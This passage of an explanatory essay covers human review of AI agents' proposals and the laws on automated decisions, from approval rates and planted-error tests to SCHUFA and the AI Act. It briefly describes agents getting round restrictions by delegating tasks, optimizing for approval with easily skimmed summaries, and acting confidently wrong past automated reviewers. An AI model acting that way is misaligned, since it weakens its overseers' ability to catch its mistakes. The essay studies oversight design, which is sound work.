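Outside coding, some agents already run with no person involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents. Six were business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, on which an event such as a new email can start an agent that completes its task without human involvement. People decide in advance what will start the agent and what it may do. Users of five of the 30 agents couldn't easily step in after sending a request.

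Anthropic's data suggest that people are also less involved in harder work. In a sample of actions by agents that other companies built on its models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, though a model made these classifications without full information about safeguards or later review.

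Like Anthropic, OpenAI has automated review, which its coding agent Codex offers as a permission mode called Auto-review. Unlike Devin's check on its own confidence, a separate reviewer can stop an agent that is confidently wrong, as long as the reviewer doesn't make the same mistake.

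## What makes people review the proposals that matter?

People will probably review proposals better if the system asks for approval less often and gives advice mainly where they tend to go wrong. Warnings that the AI may be mistaken are very easy to add, but they have worked in some experiments and not in others.

### Ask less often

Suppose a clerk can spend ten minutes a day reviewing her assistant's proposals. If the assistant asks her to review 100 actions, she has six seconds for each, but people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds to judge even the most minimal prompt. If it asks about only five, she has two minutes for each, enough to open last month's invoice.

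An agent can make fewer requests by asking people to approve whole plans instead of single commands. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though that doesn't prove they read plans more carefully. An agent could also ask only about actions that are hard to reverse. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends two further methods. In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. A clerk who sees ten queued payments side by side may notice that two go to the same new account. Automated pre-checks handle questions that need no judgement. For example, software can compare each account number with the one on file, so only the mismatches reach the clerk.

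When an agent asks for approval less often, nobody checks the actions it doesn't ask about. A user who approves a sensible plan may not find out that the agent carried out one step badly, and an agent that wrongly classes a deletion as reversible won't ask about it. The evidence that fewer requests would raise the catch rate is also indirect, because Anthropic's testers may have caught less as their sessions went on for reasons other than fatigue.

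### Make actions easy to undo

If a user can cheaply reverse a mistake, she may not need to approve the action first. Under the earlier review formula, if 2 percent of proposals are bad and a reviewer catches 90 percent of them, advance review saves money only when each mistake costs more than $55.

Suppose a bad edit costs $500 if it is permanent, but only $10 if the user can restore the old version. If she can restore it 95 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $500 = $34.50. That is below $55, so letting the agent proceed and repairing its mistakes afterward is cheaper. If she can restore it only 31 percent of the time, the average loss is about $348, and she should review the edit first.

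In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 31 percent of file-damage incidents were easy to undo. The share for ordinary mistakes is probably higher, because people are more likely to report disasters. Still, the reports show that users can't assume they will be able to undo a mistake.

Undoing an action also requires someone to notice the mistake in time. The assistant could hold each payment for a day so that the clerk can cancel it, but it would still be acting unless stopped, and she would still have to find the forged invoice.

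### Stay silent when the system is unsure

A system can also withhold its recommendation, although this throws away information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding can improve decisions if people face an extra penalty for being wrong after going against advice.

In one of their examples, the chance of a bad outcome is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number, and the machine gives her a risk score based on the other. She loses 1 point if she takes the risk and the outcome is bad, or if she plays safe and the outcome would have been good.

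Suppose the machine's number is 0.51 and the person's is 0.2. The chance of a bad outcome is then 35.5 percent, so she should take the risk, which has an expected loss of 0.355, compared with 0.645 for playing safe. The machine's score is calculated without her number and comes to 50.5 percent, which implies that she should play safe. If she faces an extra penalty of 2 for going against the score and being wrong, her expected loss from taking the risk rises to 0.355 × 3 = 1.065, and she plays safe.

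Suppose the machine instead gives no output whenever its number is close to one half. When she gets no output, she assumes the number is about 0.5 and puts the chance of a bad outcome at 35 percent instead of 35.5. She has lost almost no information and has no recommendation to defy, so she takes the risk.

With this penalty, her average loss is 0.354 if the machine always gives its score. If it withholds the middle 41 percent of scores, her loss falls to 0.340. Someone who always saw the score and faced no penalty would lose 0.333, so withholding those scores removes about two thirds of the harm that the penalty causes. For a person who faces no penalty, however, withholding scores only takes away useful information.

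A "don't know" option helps more when the system's only other outputs are "safe" and "risky". In the earlier example where the penalty raised the average loss to about 0.21, adding "don't know" for the middle third of cases lowers it to about 0.14. Most of that gain comes from the extra information in a third output, since the loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 even without a penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if "don't know" carries no penalty, a well-chosen rule that includes it leads to decisions at least as good as the person's or the machine's alone.

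The system needs a sensible default for cases where the assistant makes no recommendation. If it makes none on the printing firm's invoice and the payment still goes out at three o'clock, the clerk may never learn that the assistant was unsure.

### Give advice where people go wrong

The algorithm that is most accurate on its own doesn't always give people the best advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) showed this with 1,083 people who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76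 percent of the time.

The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring everyone with personality type E, because the engineers among them made hiring the better choice overall. But people already knew to hire engineers. A second algorithm ignored the engineers and gave the best advice for the other jobs, so it recommended rejecting type E. The researchers also tested a version of each algorithm that made no recommendation for the personality types where people's own knowledge was a better guide.

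| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5 percent |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2 percent |
| Most accurate algorithm, sometimes silent | 78.8 percent |
| Algorithm that ignores engineers | 81.6 percent |
| Algorithm that ignores engineers, sometimes silent | 80.1 percent |

Staying silent improved the ordinary algorithm but not the one that ignored engineers, and the small difference between those two versions could be due to chance.

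The algorithm that helped people most would have done worse alone than the most accurate one, because it would have rejected some good engineers. It helped because people overrode it in those cases. They overrode 25.6 percent of its recommendations, compared with 19.7 percent for the most accurate algorithm. A high override rate can therefore be a sign that the advice and the person complement each other.

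Participants still made about five mistakes in 25 with the last algorithm in the table, while a perfectly rational person would have made only one. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its advice was too complicated. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the results were stronger among those who got every question right.

The researchers knew exactly what the participants knew, but employers usually don't have this information about their employees. They could instead learn from people's past mistakes, the researchers propose. The designer looks at decisions people made without AI and finds the kinds of case in which they usually erred in the same direction. The system then recommends the opposite choice in those cases and makes no recommendation in the others.

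For example, a company might find that its clerks used to pay most invoices with new account numbers, and that many of those invoices were forged. The assistant would then recommend holding such invoices and leave the rest to the clerks. This approach requires records of how earlier cases turned out, which often don't exist. For instance, a court has no record of what a detained defendant would have done if released. The approach also assumes that people are at least as likely to take advice when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right.

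### Show the evidence without a verdict

Instead of recommending an action, a system can help people explore the evidence for and against it. To see what difference this makes, it isn't enough to count correct answers. Imagine two clerks who each judge 100 genuine invoices and 100 forged ones:

| | Genuine invoices paid | Forged invoices paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious clerk | 67 | 15 | 48 |
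| Lenient clerk | 85 | 33 | 48 |

Both are right 76 percent of the time, but the lenient clerk pays 18 more forged invoices. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people tell cases apart (their sensitivity, *d*′) from how much evidence they need before they say yes (their criterion, *c*). If *H* is the share of genuine invoices that a clerk pays and *F* the share of forged ones, then

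*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where Z converts a share into the matching position on a bell curve. Both clerks have a *d*′ of about 1.5. The cautious clerk's *c* is about +0.3 and the lenient clerk's is about −0.3, which means that the lenient clerk needs less evidence to pay.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used this method in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some with misleading clues, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten more without. Some worked without AI, and the others had help from a simulated one that was right 70 percent of the time.

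| Help from the AI | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who got any kind of recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence. When the recommendation was plain or came with an explanation, people also required less evidence in the later rounds than in the practice rounds. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered the evidence they required just as much. These "experts" were ordinary participants, so the result may not apply to professionals such as doctors.

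People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. The benefit is less certain than the extra time, because the difference between −0.19 and −0.09 could be due to chance.

Requiring less evidence isn't always bad. People without AI were very cautious in this task, with an estimated criterion of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the middle. That shift might help a clerk who holds up too many genuine invoices, but it would be dangerous for one who already pays too many forged ones.

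### Make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe several kinds. The system can have people record their own decision before they see the recommendation, let them choose whether and when to see it, or ask a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

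These prompts probably work best when people have to make the right check to answer them. If the clerk has to type in the account number from last month's invoice before the assistant shows its proposal, she will see that the number has changed. A screen that asks only whether she is sure lets her click "yes" by reflex.

The later experiment by Benk and Miller suggests that offering people a chance to think isn't enough. Participants who got a recommendation along with tools for exploring alternatives still required less evidence than people without AI. They might have used the tools differently if they had made their own judgement first, but the experiment didn't test this.

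Judging first also removes much of the reason for using an agent. A programmer who had to write each command before seeing the agent's version might as well work alone. Judging first is more practical for a few important decisions, such as whether to replace a live database. People may also dislike the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

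### Warn people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings take seconds to read and are easy to add to any product. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments on whether they work. Participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or more light cells, to diagnose a fictional disease. An AI labelled each of the 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours.

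The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the same accuracy. The second, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group without AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI labelled wrongly.

| Experiment | No warning | Warning | Other group |
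|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 percent | 13 percent ("20% of the recommendations are wrong") | 20 percent ("80% are correct") |
| 2 | 30 percent | 17 percent | – |
| 3 | 35 percent | 32 percent | 4 percent (no AI) |

The general warning nearly halved mistakes in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, although the wording was the same. In the first experiment, telling people about the 20 percent error rate clearly helped only in the second half of the task. The difference in results between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings could be chance. Warnings didn't seem to make people reject good advice, at least in the first experiment, where the groups did about equally well on the other samples.

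In the third experiment, people who used the AI made many more mistakes than people without it, on a task that is easy to do unaided. Not knowing that the AI made mistakes doesn't explain this result. Over 80 percent of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average these people put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent.

A warning may do more to protect people's later decisions. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24 percent of the kind of samples it had got wrong. People who had been warned misjudged 15 percent, and people who had never used the AI misjudged 6 percent. Only the difference between 24 and 6 percent was statistically significant, so it isn't clear how much the warning helped.

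### Plant mistakes to test reviewers

Airport security software can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. The same method can measure how well people review an AI's proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

Planted errors are easier to interpret than other measures of attention. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people review faster, override less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But a reviewer may override less because the agent has improved. With a planted error, the right answer is known in advance, so approving it is clearly the reviewer's mistake.

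Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a clerk catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent. If she reviews 40 proposals a day and one in 100 has a planted error, it takes 50 working days for her to review 20 of them. A company can get an answer sooner by pooling results from many clerks, though it then learns less about each of them.

Planted errors might also keep people alert. If one real proposal in 100 is bad, planting one more bad proposal doubles the number a reviewer could catch. Telling her afterwards which ones she missed could help too, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more defects after seeing their earlier results. Mitchell and colleagues propose the method without testing it, so neither effect is certain for people who supervise AI agents.

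The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every command to erase the whole computer may still miss a routine-looking script that sends data to an outside server. The planted errors also have to be harmless if she approves them, as in Anthropic's test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results of such tests to monitor and judge their staff. Reviewers might then concentrate on spotting the tests instead of the real errors.

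### When the AI should stop and ask

An agent can also choose when to involve a person. It should check with the user when the probability that she would object, multiplied by the loss from going ahead, is greater than the cost of interrupting her. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent told to "cancel my job" has picked the wrong job, and cancelling that job would cost $200. Asking is then worth about $20, which is far more than a minute of the user's time is worth. As with Devin, though, this fails if the agent is confidently wrong.

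Developers have begun to write down what they expect of their models in such cases. OpenAI introduced the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the changes, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should check with the user if it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection, and should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary.

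The Model Spec also limits how far the model may act on its guesses about people. For example, it can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Under the same rule, an agent should not stretch an earlier approval to cover something new. If the clerk approved the printing firm's last three invoices, the assistant can reasonably predict that she will approve the next one, but she has never approved a payment to the new account.

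According to Mowshowitz, the new version also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. For example, an assistant that may not make payments shouldn't ask another agent to make them. Users can also now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets this change but reports that it may make little practical difference.

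Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Rules make it easier to check whether a model asked when it should have, while good judgement matters more in situations nobody anticipated. He also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A difficult case might be one where a user wants a job done quickly and the agent is 85 percent sure what she means.

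These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but not how often the models behave that way. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments or how often it fails to ask when it should.

### How the AI should ask

A request for approval should state the exact effect of the action. For example, "Delete 214 files from the backup folder? No other copies exist" shows the user what she would lose, while "Run cleanup.sh?" gives her little to judge. Hossain and colleagues applied the same idea when they organised approval screens around consequences.

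The agent should also give its reasons without pressing for a yes. The invoice assistant could write, "The invoice matches the order, so I recommend paying it." It could instead write, "The invoice matches the order, but the account number is new and I haven't confirmed it." Both statements are true, but only the second mentions the new account number, which the clerk needs to check. The omission matters because an explanation can make people less careful, as it seems to have done in Benk and Miller's experiment.

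OpenAI's guidance supports this way of asking. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec, models should also be truthful about their actions and uncertainty, and strengthen people's ability to make their own choices.

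### Do current designs serve the reviewer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better requests won't be enough, because developers design agents around the agent's process rather than the reviewer's needs. A person using an agent has to supervise it while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and its interface shows them as they come. The agent asks for permission when it needs to continue, which may be when she is least prepared to judge.

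They also argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. People who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill and awareness they need to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case in which it fails. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

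Much of this is plausible, but the evidence on AI agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports of losing focus and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They describe the feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. Their remedies include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and rewarding careful review instead of output. These have the advantage of not relying on people to notice their own fatigue, but the paper doesn't test them.

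Users who find review too demanding may switch it off. Suppose extra friction raises the catch rate from 13.6 to 30 percent. If more than about 55 percent of users then turn off review, more bad actions will get through than before. This is a realistic concern because, according to Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with prompts off.

The severity of the problem depends partly on who controls the setting. A company can require a second signature on large payments and prevent its clerks from removing the rule, while a programmer working alone can turn off anything that annoys her. It also depends on how often the friction occurs. Many people who turned off Claude Code's prompts were probably tired of approving routine commands, so their choice is weak evidence of how they would react to one demanding question a week.

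## Does a person's approval make the decision theirs?

Clicking to approve an AI's proposal is enough to put a person's name on the decision, but several laws require more before the decision counts as a human one. These laws rely on the person who can override the AI to protect everyone the decision affects. If she approves proposals without reading them, an organisation may formally comply while those people get little protection.

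In the invoice example, the company that saves time by skipping checks also loses the money if a forgery gets through. In lending, by contrast, the applicant bears much of the harm from a wrongful refusal. Suppose a bank's software proposes to refuse 100 personal loans. A loan officer sees each applicant's name, score and proposed outcome, and he can open the full file. He spends eight seconds on each case, about 13 minutes in all, and confirms 99 of the refusals.

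Eight seconds is too short for the reviewer to read a loan file, though his 99 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove that he did a bad job.

### Four legal tests

| Law | The test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whether the decision is "based solely on automated processing" | In force, with changes proposed |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | In force |
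| California: privacy rules on automated decisions | Whether a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Adopted in 2025, with compliance due by January 1, 2027 |
| EU: Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether people can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse the output | Applies to credit assessment from December 2, 2027 |

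Article 22 allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

If the officer's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply and the applicant loses the rights it provides. A token approval can therefore leave her with fewer rights than full automation would, which creates an incentive to add one.

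European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The loan officer has the authority, but he can't have considered much data in eight seconds.

### The SCHUFA ruling

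The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much influence a score had on a lender's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

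The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

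SCHUFA had supplied a prediction without a recommendation, but the court treated it as a decision because of how banks used it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on the factual finding about refusals. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the ruling covers banks whose staff took part in decisions but almost always followed the score. The judgment doesn't specify how carefully a bank employee must review a score for the decision to become the bank's own.

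If the loan officer's scores come from an outside agency, his 99 confirmations are strong evidence that the score is already the decision, because the question here is how much the score influences the outcome, not how carefully he reviews it. An officer who spent an hour on every file and agreed with 99 refusals would have the same approval rate, and the ruling might well apply to his bank too.

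The ruling applies less clearly to a bank that runs its own software. The court was concerned with three parties, where one had the explanation and another had the final say. A bank with its own software has both, so the case would probably depend on whether the officer's involvement was more than token.

Article 22 still applies, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February, after which the two sides will negotiate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger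 Datenschutz* (2026).

### The officer in London and Los Angeles

The UK test uses the word "meaningful" but doesn't define it with a checklist. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits. A refusal based almost entirely on a credit score and confirmed in eight seconds would probably fail.

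Failing the test doesn't make the refusal unlawful in the UK. The 2025 Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. So the applicant is better off if the bank admits that the software decided.

California's test is more concrete. The loan officer may know how to read the score and have the authority to change the outcome, but he fails the test because he doesn't open the file, and the test also requires him to analyse the score along with other relevant information. The software then counts as automated decision-making technology, and the business has to notify people. It generally also has to let them opt out, unless they can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules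 cover lending, although California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under a federal financial privacy law.

An officer could pass this test and still add nothing to the decision. If he read every file and then deferred to the score each time, he would have understood the output, analysed the other information and kept his authority. The SCHUFA approach would be more likely to catch him, because it depends on how closely outcomes follow the score.

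### What Article 14 would add

Article 14 mainly governs how providers design high-risk AI systems. The bank's software could meet the requirements in the table with a warning about automation bias and a working "reverse" button, even if the officer confirmed each refusal in eight seconds. A related article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or time per case.

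These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

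Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the 16-month delay matters more than its length suggests. A private bank could keep using an old scoring system for years without Article 14 ever applying to it. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The same regulation softened a duty to train staff, from ensuring that they understand AI to taking measures that support their understanding.

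### Not looking, and looking but deferring

The legal tests concern what the bank owes the applicant, but whether the officer deserves blame depends on why he confirmed the refusals. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway.

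Suppose one of the 99 applicants is a freelance designer whose income varies from month to month but easily covers the repayments. If the officer has time to open her file and doesn't, he shows weak automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues compare this to negligence. He meant no harm, but he could have taken the care his job required.

Suppose instead that he opens the file, judges that she can probably repay, and knows that the software learned from data with few freelancers in it. He still confirms the refusal because the software has usually been right, and he gives that record more weight than what he knows about this applicant. This is strong automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as a failure of judgement rather than of attention.

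Neither charge is fair if the officer couldn't realistically have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available only if someone with the right expertise could recognise it without unreasonable effort, and they exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload. If the bank gives the officer 15 minutes for 100 files, most of the blame belongs to the bank. They apply the same reasoning to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on some targets that an AI system called Lavender proposed during the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

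Pressure from an employer can also lead people to approve a recommendation they don't trust. An officer may confirm a refusal, for example, because the recommendation protects him from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk.

### Is it always wrong to defer?

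Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational, especially when a system clearly outperforms people on a task they can't check. They object to deferring when a person has specific reasons to think the system is wrong in the case in front of her.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI, the pathologists dropped their own assessment for the AI's. This improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such errors more common, though it made them larger.

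The 38 harmful switches are weak evidence of too much trust. If an AI were right in 80 percent of its disagreements with a doctor, always deferring would be her best policy, yet one deferral in five would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The pathologists' switches were harmful more often than that, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, gives a clearer sign that people defer to advice because it comes from an AI. Players first looked at another player's record and judged whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he very likely wouldn't, 6 percent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 percent did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

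Jovchevski and colleagues also argue on moral grounds, regardless of error rates, that when a decision could seriously harm someone, whoever makes it owes that person reasons specific to her case. The officer could tell the designer that her income is too low for the repayments, and she could answer with a bank statement. If he says only that the software is usually right, she has no claim about her case to dispute. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider a harmful mistake by a deferential human worse than the same mistake by a system with openly delegated authority, because the human was there to exercise judgement.

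That last claim is debatable. The designer loses the loan either way, and the officer's own judgement might be worse than the software's, as it was for most of the bail judges. Demanding a personal reason could also tempt the officer to invent one. The argument is strongest when he already has a good reason to doubt the software but ignores that reason.

### The person who absorbs the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the people closest to it take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover control. Public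 accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left them with little practice and a sudden, confusing emergency.

The loan officer could end up in the same position. If a regulator finds that the bank wrongly refused loans to hundreds of freelancers, the log will have his name beside each refusal, but no record of who bought the software, set the batch size or decided that he should see only a score.

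Elish's argument is compatible with holding reviewers accountable in some cases. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer automation errors when they knew beforehand that they would answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But accountability can improve an officer's work only if he has the time and information to do it differently, and otherwise it only affects who gets punished.

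### When oversight protects a bad tool

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools without fixing them.

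Suppose ten of the software's 100 proposed refusals are wrong because it underrates freelancers, and the officer's single override corrects one of them. The bank can point to the officer when a critic asks about errors, but nine people are still wrongly refused loans. Retraining the software on better data, or not using it for freelancers, might help all ten.

Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green would also let the public review and reject the plan. A bank isn't subject to that kind of democratic control, but a regulator could demand the same evidence, such as the share of planted errors the officer catches.

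The experiments on catch rates and overrides support the first half of Green's argument fairly well, although some reviewers catch most errors. The second half is harder to test because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected or fixed a tool if it hadn't been able to promise human oversight, and those decisions leave few records.

### Someone to appeal to

One reply to these critics is that a named decision-maker is useful even if he didn't read the file the first time. The designer can write to him, ask for reasons and send evidence that the software never had. With full automation and no appeal, she may have nobody to ask. Even when people are involved, though, they may be unable to give reasons. In OQ's case, the agency referred her to the lender, and the lender couldn't explain the score.

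Appeals also use a reviewer's time well. Reviewing 100 refusals for two minutes each takes as long as reviewing ten appeals for 20 minutes each, and the people who appeal have often already found the mistake.

An appeal helps only if the applicant knows about it and has the time and confidence to use it, and many people who were wrongly refused will give up. Appeals also catch only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. And they come too late for decisions that can't be undone.

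The appeal should probably go to a colleague who has the full file and the power to reverse the decision, because the officer who clicked "confirm" may defend his own choice. A bank could then say openly that its software makes the first decision and put its staff's time into the appeals. This would serve the designer better than the officer's eight-second review did, but it supports automation with a good appeal process, not having staff approve decisions without reading the files.
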